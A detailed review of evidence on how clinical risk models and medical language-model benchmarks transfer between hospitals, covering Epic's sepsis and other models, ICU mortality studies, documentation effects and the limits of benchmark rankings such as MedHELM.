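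Tuttle and colleagues at Tufts tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86, higher than that of the tuned versions at Michigan and OHSU. At a threshold of 25, it caught 62% of cases with a specificity of 88%, almost the same as at OHSU. Much of version 2's advantage over version 1 may therefore not depend on tuning. But the hospitals were different, and Tuttle and colleagues used a simpler measure of organ failure in their definition of sepsis. Neither study ran the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, which would test the effect of tuning directly.

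The Tufts study also found that the evaluation method can matter more than the hospital. The AUROC of 0.86 uses one score per hospitalisation: the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of less than five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. When the researchers evaluated the model's predictions hour by hour, the average AUROC was 0.62. Many hospitals mute further alarms for several hours after the first one. When the researchers simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can mute a later correct one.

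The drop from 0.86 to 0.62 is more than twice the range across the four health systems. Those systems' scores also fell, but by less, when the researchers evaluated individual predictions. For predicting sepsis within the next 12 hours, AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85, and staff would have to check 21 to 35 alarms to find one case. A hospital comparing its own result with a published one needs to know which evaluation method the study used.

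### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues at Northwell, a New York health system, reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. They pooled the results for the five tools that had more than one study. The deterioration index in the table below predicts which patients on a ward will die or need intensive care.

| Tool | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's figure |
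|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.79 | 0.63 and 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.54 and 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.51 and 0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.76 | 0.71 and 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.58 and 0.65 | 0.77 |

Some of the low results come from unusual groups of patients. The 0.51 for readmission is from 467 people receiving antibiotics through a drip at home, and the 0.63 for deterioration is from 500 patients with COVID. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life index included only cancer patients, many of whom are seriously ill, which makes it harder to identify those who will die soonest. The third study, of more than 200,000 people aged 65 or over, found an AUROC of 0.82. That is 0.07 below Epic's 0.89, about half the gap between Epic's figure and the pooled one.

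A single study of the deterioration index at seven Yale New Haven hospitals is a better guide to the variation between hospitals. The index's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, even though the hospitals belong to one organisation.

The pooled average can also mislead a hospital about what to expect. For version 1 of the sepsis model, the average has a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That interval describes only the uncertainty about the average, and 5 of the 11 individual results fall outside it. A hospital could get a result well below 0.61 even if nothing went wrong in its test.

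Epic's reply appeared in April 2026 in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. A spokesperson said most of the studies covered first-generation models, and the current sepsis model has built-in localisation "designed to address the site-level variability". The spokesperson also cited the study of the four health systems and said Epic already advises customers to validate its models locally.

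The first point is correct for sepsis, because all the pooled sepsis studies tested version 1. But more than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025, so the results were still relevant. The second point describes the feature's purpose, but the study that Epic cites found large differences between sites that had all used the feature. Epic and its critics agree that a hospital should test the model on its own patients.

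### Mortality models in intensive care

Epic's customers can compare only the models that Epic sells, but Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) trained their own for *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*. They used records from 2014 and 2015 in a public database of American intensive care units. For each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, they trained a simple model to predict death in hospital from 14 facts about a patient's first 24 hours, such as age, vital signs and blood results. They then tested each model at the other hospitals. They used 1,631 stays from each hospital so that differences in the number of stays would not affect the comparison.

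The median AUROC at the new hospital was 0.80, and half of the results were between 0.78 and 0.83. AUROC fell by a median of 0.018 compared with the hospital where the model was trained. The middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032, so some models scored higher at the new hospital. For models trained at the hospital with the most stays, the median loss was 0.087.

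The predicted probabilities were less reliable than the ranking. Singh and colleagues measured this with the calibration slope, which is 1 if the predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 if they are too extreme. In symbols, the slope is b in

log-odds of the true risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

where the log-odds of a risk p is log(p / (1 − p)). The median slope was 0.85. If a is 0, a patient with a predicted risk of 2% then has a true risk of about 3.5%, and one with a predicted risk of 80% has a true risk of about 77%. A quarter of the slopes were below 0.73, at which a predicted 2% means more than 5%. A hospital that used such a model to decide who can safely leave intensive care would underestimate the danger to its apparently safest patients.

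The median slope fell by 0.074 between the old hospital and the new one, which accounts for about half of its distance from 1 at the new hospital. The rest was probably there before the move, because a model trained on so few deaths tends to make extreme predictions even at the hospital where it was trained.

When the researchers combined hospitals by region and trained on 5,000 stays, the models performed almost as well in other regions as in their own. The median AUROC stayed at 0.80, and the calibration slope rose to 0.97. The regional models also had three times as much training data, which would improve the slope by itself, so the improvement may not come from combining hospitals.

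AUROC was also a poor guide to fairness. When models moved between hospitals, the share of deaths they missed differed by a median of 9 percentage points between Black, Hispanic and Asian patients as one group and everyone else. Which group fared worse depended on the pair of hospitals, and neither AUROC nor the calibration slope showed where the difference was large.

The loss is larger across published models. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies of models that predict when intensive care patients will get worse. Only 84, or 15%, had tested the model at a hospital that supplied none of the training data. AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at these outside hospitals. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the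 ICU* (2023), by the same group, had found the same average loss in 39 studies.

Part of this loss would probably have occurred without a change of hospital. If a study had tried several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that did best in internal testing. That algorithm's score is usually partly due to luck, so it would do a little worse on any new patients, including those at the same hospital. The evidence is also less varied than 84 studies would suggest, because 70 of them used one or both of two public American databases, MIMIC and the one that Singh and colleagues used, and 36 used no other data.

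### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University's sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, is the best evidence that a risk model can work at other hospitals. Its developers trained it on Duke hospital records from 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues then tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four departments. Duke's own figures range from 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the patients and period, so the model did at least as well in Ohio as at Duke, five years after its training data ended.

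The result is impressive for a model moved to another state, and it shows that a sepsis model can keep its accuracy when it moves. But several features of the test made success easier. The four departments belong to one health system, so they are more like the sister hospitals in Cleveland than like four independent buyers. The test covered only the first 36 hours after arrival at an emergency department. The developers had also used the same definition of sepsis before, and it relies on vital signs and laboratory values that the model receives as inputs.

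The share of sepsis cases that the alarms caught varied much more between departments than the AUROC did. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports results with each department's threshold set so that 20% of alarms are correct. The alarms then caught 76% and 71% of sepsis cases at the two departments attached to hospitals, and 61% and 27% at the two standalone ones. The department with 27% had the highest AUROC of the four, 0.960. Sepsis is probably rarer there, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are real cases, and the threshold has to be very high for 20% of alarms to be correct.

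## How much of the movement is due to documentation?

Sepsis Watch's low catch rate at one Ohio emergency department may be unrelated to how the staff there keep records. A drop in score at a new hospital is weak evidence of a documentation effect, because the patients, their treatment, the share of patients who have the condition, the sample size and the labels usually change too.

As with the sepsis definitions, prevalence alone can produce a large swing in PPV, and it affects F1 as well. Suppose two hospitals keep records in the same way, and a model at both catches 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If the prevalence is p, then

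PPV = 0.80p / (0.80p + 0.10(1 − p))

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 20 | 70 |
| Ill and flagged | 16 | 56 |
| Healthy but flagged | 98 | 93 |
| PPV | 14% | 38% |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

PPV and F1 more than double, although neither the model nor the record-keeping has changed.

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence in this way, but it depends on how much the patients vary. Ranking a man with a sprained ankle below a man in shock is easier than ranking patients who are all in intensive care. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* measures this variety by the standard deviation, s, of the log-odds of the predicted risks. If every predicted risk is correct, the condition is rare, and the log-odds are normally distributed, AUROC is approximately Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.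 AUROC is then 0.80 when s is 1.2 and 0.71 when s is 0.8. Even if a model's predicted risks are all correct, its AUROC could therefore fall by 0.09 just because it moved to a hospital with more uniform patients.

Treatment can change a model's score because a hospital that gives antibiotics sooner may prevent the deterioration the model predicted, and the warning then counts as a false alarm. Scores also vary by chance in small tests. With 50 ill patients, a model whose true sensitivity is 80% will typically score between 69% and 91%. Changing the definition of sepsis raised one model's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 on the same patients.

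### Sicker patients, lower scores

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction*, point to case mix as a reason performance varies between hospitals. They evaluated Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the researchers think sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other conditions in sicker patients. They suggest that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less ill.

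This explanation is plausible. A patient having chemotherapy can have a fever, a fast pulse and an abnormal white cell count without having sepsis, so a hospital with many such patients gives the model harder pairs of patients to rank. All nine hospitals must also have used Epic's software to run the model, so differences between vendors can't explain the variation.

But the result doesn't rule out documentation as a cause. Hospitals with many cancer patients are often large teaching hospitals, where residents write long notes and staff may order tests more readily. With only nine hospitals, it is very hard to separate the effects of these habits from those of having sicker patients.

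### Reweighting patients to match

One way to remove case mix is to give more weight to the patients at each hospital who resemble patients at the other. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) does this with a shared group, made up of the kinds of patients common at both places. Let E_A(G) be the model's average error on patient group G if outcomes follow the pattern at hospital A. When the model moves from A to B, the change in error is

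[E_A(shared) − E_A(A's patients)] + [E_B(shared) − E_A(shared)] + [E_B(B's patients) − E_B(shared)]

The first and last terms measure the effect of having different patients. The middle term measures the effect of differences in how the model's inputs relate to the outcome.

The method classifies patients by the inputs, which come from the record. For example, Boston staff measured lactate far more often than Memphis staff did, so two equally ill patients can count as different kinds of patient because only one has a lactate result. Part of the effect of documentation then appears in the terms for case mix. Matching only on facts that staff record similarly everywhere, such as age and sex, avoids this but leaves differences in how ill the patients are.

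*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) examines a readmission model that was 70% accurate on general patients and 53% accurate on patients with heart failure. The paper's method attributed most of the drop to differences between the patients. Two diagnosis categories contributed most, one of them "mental and substance use disorder in remission". Such results can be hard to interpret, because a patient with that history gets the diagnosis only if someone asks about it and records it. Some of the apparent difference in case mix may therefore be a difference in record-keeping.

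*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) reports a partly simulated test in which an intensive care mortality model was moved from Midwestern to Southern hospitals. Balancing the ages in the training data reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%, and that share is clearly due to the patients. Differences in vital signs among patients of the same age and background also contributed heavily to the drop, but they could reflect either sicker patients or different measuring habits.

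### One hospital, before and after a change of software

A hospital that replaces its EHR keeps broadly the same patients and staff, at least for a while. In 2008 the Boston hospital whose records make up the MIMIC databases replaced its intensive care software, CareVue, with MetaVision. Every measurement got a new code, so heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used 21,877 intensive care stays to predict which patients would die. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. They did this once with the 181 original item codes and once after clinical experts had grouped the codes into 68 categories by meaning, so that both heart rate codes counted as heart rate. Both versions used the same patients, outcomes and types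 of model.

| Type of model | Largest drop in AUROC, original codes | Largest drop in AUROC, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network that tracks missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping the codes reduced the largest drop by 0.09 to 0.23. This is strong evidence of a documentation effect, but an extreme one, because the models had lost nearly all their familiar inputs. When a hospital installs a commercial model, staff normally match each input to the hospital's own codes first, as Mass General Brigham did for Epic's version 2. The drop that remains after grouping is a better guide to what such a hospital might face, but it also includes the effects of chance and of changes in patients and care.

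Ordinary testing would have hidden much of the problem. When Nestor and colleagues mixed data from all the years before splitting it into training and test sets, the random forest using the original codes had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 when they tested it year by year.

The same hospital went through another change in October 2015, when American hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built sepsis models from the published list of inputs to Epic's model, since Epic's code is not public. They trained the models on data from 2008–2010 and tested them on later periods, with and without the diagnosis codes.

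| AUROC | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, with codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, without codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, with codes | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, without codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

Removing the codes recovered about 0.15 for the neural network in the last period. Yang and colleagues conclude that the coding change was a major cause of the decline. That is right for the network but not for the logistic regression, which lost about 0.08 with or without the codes. A logistic regression adds nothing for a code that is absent from its input, while a network can respond erratically to a combination of inputs that was absent from its training data. The size of a documentation effect therefore depends on the model as well as the records.

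The rest of the decline probably stems more from changes in care than from documentation. Staff took fewer samples to test for bacteria in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. The Sepsis-3 definition relies on those samples, so the labels changed along with the inputs. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital's recent mergers and partnerships might have changed its patients and its practices.

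*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes a similar break in models that predict heart failure and stroke. Their AUROC fell gradually after the training period ended in 2013, then rapidly between October and December 2015. Patients don't change that much in three months, so the new codes are the likely cause of the rapid drop.

The evidence from software changes is weaker for note-reading programs. Mayo retested its asthma program after the 2018 change of EHR, but the researchers selected the patients differently, so the retest doesn't isolate the effect of the new software.

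### The same event in two records

Even within one hospital, the patients change from year to year. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the cases and labels fixed and swapping the record. They used non-medical data from aircraft repairs at GE Aerospace, aviation safety reports to NASA and American vehicle recalls.

The GE data cover 5,792 repairs of one type of cockpit display. Each repair has a customer's complaint, a technician's report after diagnosis and a description of the finished repair. The task was to identify which parts the workshop had replaced, and the labels came from its parts transactions, not from any of the three texts. The researchers trained the same type of model separately on each text and tested it on the same 1,159 repairs. Macro-F1 was 0.33 for the complaint, 0.78 for the technician's report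 and 0.91 for the repair description. Using the technician's report instead of the complaint raised macro-F1 by 0.46, while changing the model raised it by at most 0.09.

Ihshaish and colleagues say that the gap of 0.46 combines what the writer knew with how the writer recorded it, and that their design can't separate the two. The customer knew only that the screen went blank, whereas the technician had found the fault. The gap therefore shouldn't be read as the effect of writing style alone. In a hospital, the equivalent would be comparing a triage nurse's note with a discharge summary.

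The recall data come closer to isolating documentation, because manufacturers write three texts for the same filing: descriptions of the defect, its consequences and the remedy. When the task was to identify the faulty component, macro-F1 was 0.115 higher with the defect text than with the consequences text, and 0.148 higher than with the remedy text. The manufacturer had the same information throughout, so the differences reflect the purpose of each field. In the NASA data, an analyst's summary scored only 0.015 higher than the original report, and the same analysts assigned the labels.

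Another test with the NASA reports is more like moving a model between hospitals. Models trained on the first reporter's account of an event lost 0.18 when tested on a second reporter's account of the same event. But when the two accounts were about equally long, the loss was 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. The loss seems to have come more from missing content than from the change of writer.

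A 2020 clinical study cited by Ihshaish and colleagues compared types of notes from the same admissions. The most useful type depended on the outcome the model had to predict.

### Rewriting the notes

Moving a model between sites usually changes both the style and the content of the records. *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026) describes a model that writes reports on recordings of brain activity. On another site's data, its scores for matching the wording of the real reports were 0.14 to 0.20 lower than those of a model trained there, while its score for matching their meaning was 0.07 lower. This suggests style was part of the problem, but the second site also had different types of visit.

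Researchers can now use language models to reword records while trying to keep the facts the same. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how language models summarise a hospital stay, using records of 300 admissions from MIMIC-III. They inserted copies of earlier notes into the records, then replaced them with reworded versions. The rewording had no detectable effect, changing the summaries' score by at most 0.07 points on a 100-point measure of word overlap. Inserting AI-written summaries of the chart instead lowered the score by 0.28 to 0.92 points compared with the reworded notes. The content of the inserted text therefore mattered more than its wording, although the effect of content was also small.

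That test may miss important errors, because word overlap is a crude measure. When the researchers added a suspected diagnosis that the record didn't support, it often reappeared in the summaries, but their overall quality scores didn't detectably change. The rewording also put the notes in a language model's style, and nobody knows whether another hospital's style would have the same effect.

Rewriting can also remove facts. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) used three small language models to rephrase 4.6 million notes from the MIMIC databases, then trained and tested prediction models on the rephrased notes. Predictions of death, readmission and payment group were about as good as with the original notes, but F1 for assigning diagnosis codes fell by 4–10% because the rephrased notes had lost details. Rephrasing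 the notes in short pieces recovered much of the loss but introduced more false statements. The study trained and tested the prediction models on the same style of notes, so it measures how much information survived but doesn't test how well a model performs on an unfamiliar style.

Wording affects accuracy more when it is far from clinical prose. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, and checked that the original facts were still there. Twelve small open models were on average 9.6 percentage points less accurate with the patients' versions. In one case, the clinical version has "no hallucinations", while the patient says he doesn't see phantoms or spirits. Given the patient's version, most models chose a type of dementia known for hallucinations. When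 the same models first rewrote the patients' accounts as clinical cases, the accuracy gap halved.

The patients' versions were more than twice as long and often contained extra details, so the 9.6 points are not purely an effect of voice. The cases also come from exams rather than hospital records, and are most relevant to notes that quote patients at length or drafts that keep the patients' everyday words.

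Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, came closest to rewriting notes in another clinician's style. They worked with embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They took the embedding of each patient's last progress note and found a similar patient with a discharge summary by a different clinician. They subtracted the embedding of the similar patient's progress note from that of the discharge summary, and added the difference to the first patient's embedding. The result approximates the embedding of the summary the other clinician would have written for the first patient.

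Training on these examples as well as the real notes raised PPV by more than 7 percentage points and sensitivity by more than 8 on a collection that the researchers treat as another hospital's notes. It gave no such benefit on notes like the training data, as expected if the original model had relied on clinicians' styles. But the method assumes that patients with similar drugs and laboratory results are comparable. If the second clinician's patients were sicker in other ways, the added difference would include illness as well as style.

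### Which swings belong to documentation

Documentation effects measured in isolation are largest when a model can no longer extract a fact it relied on. Unfamiliar codes lowered AUROC by up to about 0.2, and unfamiliar section headings accounted for most of a 0.12 drop in F1 for Utah's influenza rules. The one direct test with recent language models detected no loss when the same fact appeared in different clinical words. These figures come from different metrics and tasks, so they can't be meaningfully averaged, but they help in judging the performance swings between real hospitals.

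| Reported swing | Due to documentation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo's asthma program at Sanford, F1 0.94 to 0.81 | Probably most of it | Adjusting the program to Sanford's notes recovered about three quarters of the loss |
| Utah's influenza rules in Pittsburgh, 0.12 below the local rules | Mostly | Both sets of rules read the same notes |
| Boston's timing models in Memphis, often no better than chance | Partly | Staff ordered tests differently, which is a difference in care as well as in the record |
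| Five Scottish health boards, F1 0.86 to 0.98 | Unknown | The number of findings and the labelling also differed |
| Epic's sepsis model, version 1, AUROC 0.54 to 0.72 in one network | Not shown | Scores were lower where sepsis was most common |
| Epic's sepsis model, version 2, AUROC 0.82 to 0.92 | Unknown | The definition of sepsis was the same, but the patients and the locally trained versions differed |

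For the risk models, none of these studies measures how much of the gap between two real hospitals is due to documentation and how much to case mix. The software and coding changes in Boston show that documentation can cause a drop as large as the whole range of version 2's scores, but they don't show that documentation caused that range.

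## Does a high place on a public benchmark carry over to a given hospital?

A hospital with no test results from its own records can look up how models score and rank on a public benchmark. A model's score may be different on the hospital's own notes, which matters if the hospital is deciding whether any model is good enough to use. The top-ranked model may also not be the best one for those notes, which matters if the hospital is deciding which model to buy. The evidence that scores change is much stronger than the evidence that the best model changes.

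### What benchmarks contain

Many well-known medical benchmarks consist of exam questions. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) gives MedQA, from the American licensing exam, and MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams, as typical examples. An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, in tidy prose, and has one correct answer. Working notes are much messier. In the Oregon intensive care unit, for example, residents copied about half of their text, and some of the copied lines were out of date. A model reading such a note has to find the relevant facts and work out which of two contradictory lines is current. Exam questions also no longer separate strong models, since models were scoring about 99% on MedQA by 2025, according to Bedi and colleagues.

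Exam questions and their answers circulate on the internet, so a model may have seen them in training. If so, its score partly measures memory. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) checked 53 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that many did not guard against this. It also found that the benchmarks were far removed from clinical practice and neglected robustness.

Other benchmarks use published case reports. PMC-Patients, for example, contains about 167,000 patient summaries from journal articles. Physicians write case reports for strangers, so they spell out what a colleague on the ward would already know, and editors tidy the prose. Synthetic notes, which a clinician or a language model invents, avoid privacy problems but can be too uniform. When Mikkelsen had a small language model write 500 notes, their lengths had a standard deviation of only 26 tokens (words or parts of words),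 compared with about 143 for a collection of real transcribed reports.

Real records contain the templates, abbreviations and copied text that the other sources lack, but those researchers can share come from few places. Most outside tests of intensive care models, for example, relied on the same two American databases. A model that does well on MIMIC has been tested on one Boston hospital's way of keeping records.

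The systematic review covers 519 language model evaluations from January 2022 to February 2024, only 5% of which used real patient data. Nearly half (44.5%) tested medical knowledge, mainly with exam questions. Four studies dealt with writing clinical notes and one with billing codes. Almost all the evaluations (95.4%) measured accuracy, while 15.8% looked at fairness, bias or toxicity, 14.8% at robustness and 1.2% at calibration or uncertainty.

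Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 studies up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. The share using real data has probably risen, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. The older review included preprints, while the newer one covered only peer-reviewed studies, and the two teams may have defined "real" data differently.

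Newer benchmarks also make more use of health records. *LLMEval-Med* (2025) has 2,996 questions that are based on health records and clinical scenarios and were reviewed by medical professionals. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a language model that generates questions and answers from real records with patients' identities removed, so clinicians don't have to update the test by hand.

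### Edited and translated cases

*CardioLM* (Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of case reports in detail. The team built programs that find diseases, symptoms, procedures and medications in cardiology texts in seven European languages. The test texts come from 508 case reports in Spanish journals, which the team chose because they resemble real hospital records. Software translated the reports into the other six languages and transferred the labels, which native-speaking clinicians then corrected.

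Danu and colleagues say their scores should be read as an upper bound for real records, because the case reports lack the clipped phrases, templates, dense abbreviations and typing errors of everyday notes. They also warn that the translations keep Spanish documentation habits. For example, Spanish cardiologists abbreviate left ventricular ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, as FEVI, while Czech cardiologists write EFLK and Dutch ones LVEF. A good translation can correct the abbreviation, but it still contains the facts a Spanish physician chose to include, in the same order.

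The best program's scores were highest in Spanish for all four types of entry. For procedures, its F1 was 0.82 in Spanish and between 0.73 and 0.77 in the other languages. Translation faults may explain part of this gap, so the gap is only weak evidence that the program performs worse in Dutch or Czech. Edited prose probably raises the published score and translation faults probably lower it, so a Dutch hospital can't be sure whether its own score would be lower than the published one.

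### MedHELM's public and private halves

MedHELM covers far more of a hospital's work than exam questions do. Its 35 benchmarks span 22 kinds of task, from planning treatment to handling referrals, although 15 of these have only one benchmark each. Bedi and colleagues document who can rerun which part.

| Access | Benchmarks | Examples of content | Who can rerun them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 14 | Exam questions, journal abstracts, transcribed reports | Anyone |
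| Gated | 7 | Notes and codes from health records, including four sets from MIMIC | Users with approved access |
| Private | 14 | Hospice referrals, messages from patients, notes on children with ADHD | Authorised members of the organisation that holds the data |

Bedi and colleagues created 13 benchmarks from scratch and kept them all private to protect patients' privacy, comply with regulations and keep the cases out of models' training data. Outsiders can see the scores, but they can't read the cases, check the labels or run other models on them. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) reports that the first version had no results for two small models on eight private datasets because the team itself couldn't run those models in its secure environment.

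The public half also leaves out administrative work. Of the five benchmarks for administration, four are private and the fifth uses billing codes from MIMIC. Models had their lowest average scores in this category, between 0.53 and 0.63, compared with 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes. A hospital that reran only the public benchmarks would not detect this weakness.

The private benchmarks are probably the closest to working records, but they too reflect where they were made. The team built the administrative ones with Stanford's hospital system, and 26 of the 29 clinicians who reviewed the list of tasks were from Stanford. Stanford's diagnosis codes differed greatly from Toronto's, so its referrals may differ from other hospitals' too.

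MedHELM's overall ranking is of little help in choosing a model for one task. Bedi and colleagues compared nine models, all since overtaken by newer ones. DeepSeek R1 ranked first, winning 66% of its comparisons with other models. OpenAI's o3-mini won 64% but had a higher average score, 0.77 against 0.75. o3-mini did best at decision support, while R1 did best at communicating with patients. The smallest gap between two models that could be reliably detected ranged from 0.007 to 0.092, depending on the benchmark.

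Some low scores reflected the test format more than medical ability. In the first version, according to Stanford HAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro often lost marks because it declined to answer sensitive questions or did not follow formatting instructions. A hospital might fix the formatting errors by rewriting its prompt, which could change the models' ranking.

For tasks with written answers, the ranking also depends on the three language models that grade them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between these models and clinicians was 0.47 overall, slightly higher than agreement among clinicians (0.43). On clinical notes alone, however, it was 0.31, compared with 0.46 among clinicians. That comparison used only 31 notes, so both figures are very uncertain.

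### Do rankings hold on different kinds of text?

Mikkelsen tested this for the search step that many clinical question-answering systems rely on. When a physician asks about a patient, a search program selects documents for the language model to read. The language model can't use a note that the search program misses. Many search programs use an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers.

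The study compared ten main embedding models and two variants with altered settings. It used three collections of 500 documents each: transcribed reports from MTSamples, which covers 40 specialties, case reports from PMC-Patients, and the synthetic notes. Each query was either a few keywords or a natural sentence, and Mikkelsen indexed the documents in four ways, whole or cut into pieces. This gave 12 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 288 conditions. A query scored 1 if the right document came first in the results, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on, or 0 if it was not in the top ten. The score for each condition was the average over all queries.

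| Source of variation in the score | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of embedding model | 40.8% |
| Text collection | 24.6% |
| Keywords or sentences | 19.2% |
| Different effect of query type in different collections | 5.2% |
| Different ranking or spacing of models in different collections | 4.0% |
| Different effect of query type on different models | 2.9% |
| Everything else, including how documents were cut | about 3% |

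Mikkelsen adds up the shares for collection and query type, including their combined effect, to get 49.0%. The equivalent total for the models is 47.6%. Mikkelsen concludes that rankings are not portable and that hospitals must validate search programs on their own documents. The results support local testing, but the 24.6% for text collection is mostly irrelevant to the choice of model. To see why, write the score of model m on collection c as

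score(m, c) = average + M(m) + C(c) + I(m, c)

M is how good the model is in general, C is how easy the collection is for all models, and I is how well this model suits this collection. The gap between models 1 and 2 on the same collection is then

M(1) − M(2) + I(1, c) − I(2, c)

C has dropped out because it affects every model's score equally. A collection that lowers every score by 0.3 makes the published scores badly wrong but doesn't change which model is best. The 24.6% measures C, and only the 4.0% measures I. M was typically about three times as large as I (the square root of 40.8 / 4.0).

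That ratio makes the rankings look safer than they are, because several of the models were very weak. Their low scores increase M, but a hospital would probably leave them off its shortlist. The individual scores for keyword queries, with each document indexed whole, give a better idea of the risk. BM25 is an ordinary keyword search, not an embedding model, and gives more weight to rare words.

| Program | Transcribed reports | Case reports | Synthetic notes |
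|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic-embed-text | 0.768 | 0.460 | 0.288 |
| BGE-base | 0.759 | 0.459 | 0.253 |
| GTE-base | 0.730 | 0.413 | 0.219 |
| OpenAI's small model | 0.711 | 0.410 | 0.273 |
| BM25 | 0.694 | 0.881 | 0.266 |
| MedCPT | 0.624 | 0.569 | 0.212 |
| BioLORD | 0.581 | 0.225 | 0.162 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.129 | 0.046 | 0.014 |

Leaving aside the altered variants, the first six programs in the table were the best six on all three collections, but 8 of the 15 pairs among them swapped order between the transcribed reports and the case reports. Someone who chose Nomic for its score on transcribed reports would have got 0.460 on case reports, about half of BM25's score. ClinicalBERT scored poorly on all three collections despite its medical training.

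Across all 13 programs, including BM25 and the variants, 16 of 78 pairs swapped places between these two collections. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.59, with a wide confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.89. When the queries were sentences, tau was between 0.82 and 0.87 for the three pairs of collections, and only five to seven pairs of programs swapped. The choice of program also mattered less, because Nomic scored 0.95 on case reports and BM25 scored 0.999.

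The study's three collections are types of document, not hospitals, and one is synthetic. Mikkelsen expects real hospital notes to disturb the rankings more because they are messier. They could also disturb the rankings less, since a journal case report and a dictated report may differ more than two hospitals' discharge summaries do. The study also left out embedding models from 2024 and 2025.

The queries came from the documents the programs had to find, and many of the sentence queries were a document's opening lines. This favours keyword search and partly explains BM25's near-perfect score. As a check, Mikkelsen had GPT-4o write new queries for 300 of the documents, using only extracted facts such as the specialty and diagnosis. The rankings stayed fairly similar, with tau between 0.59 and 0.90, but some scores changed a lot. For example, BM25's score for keyword queries on the synthetic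 notes rose from 0.266 to 0.856.

### Wrong score or wrong model?

There is good evidence that a benchmark gives the wrong score for a particular hospital. A single program's scores varied widely between the five Scottish health boards, as did those of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model between four health systems. A public benchmark adds further differences, such as edited prose and a different task. The size and direction of the error are hard to predict, so a hospital can't correct the published score by subtracting a standard amount. For example, with keyword queries, most of Mikkelsen's programs did worse on case reports than on dictated reports, even though case reports are tidier.

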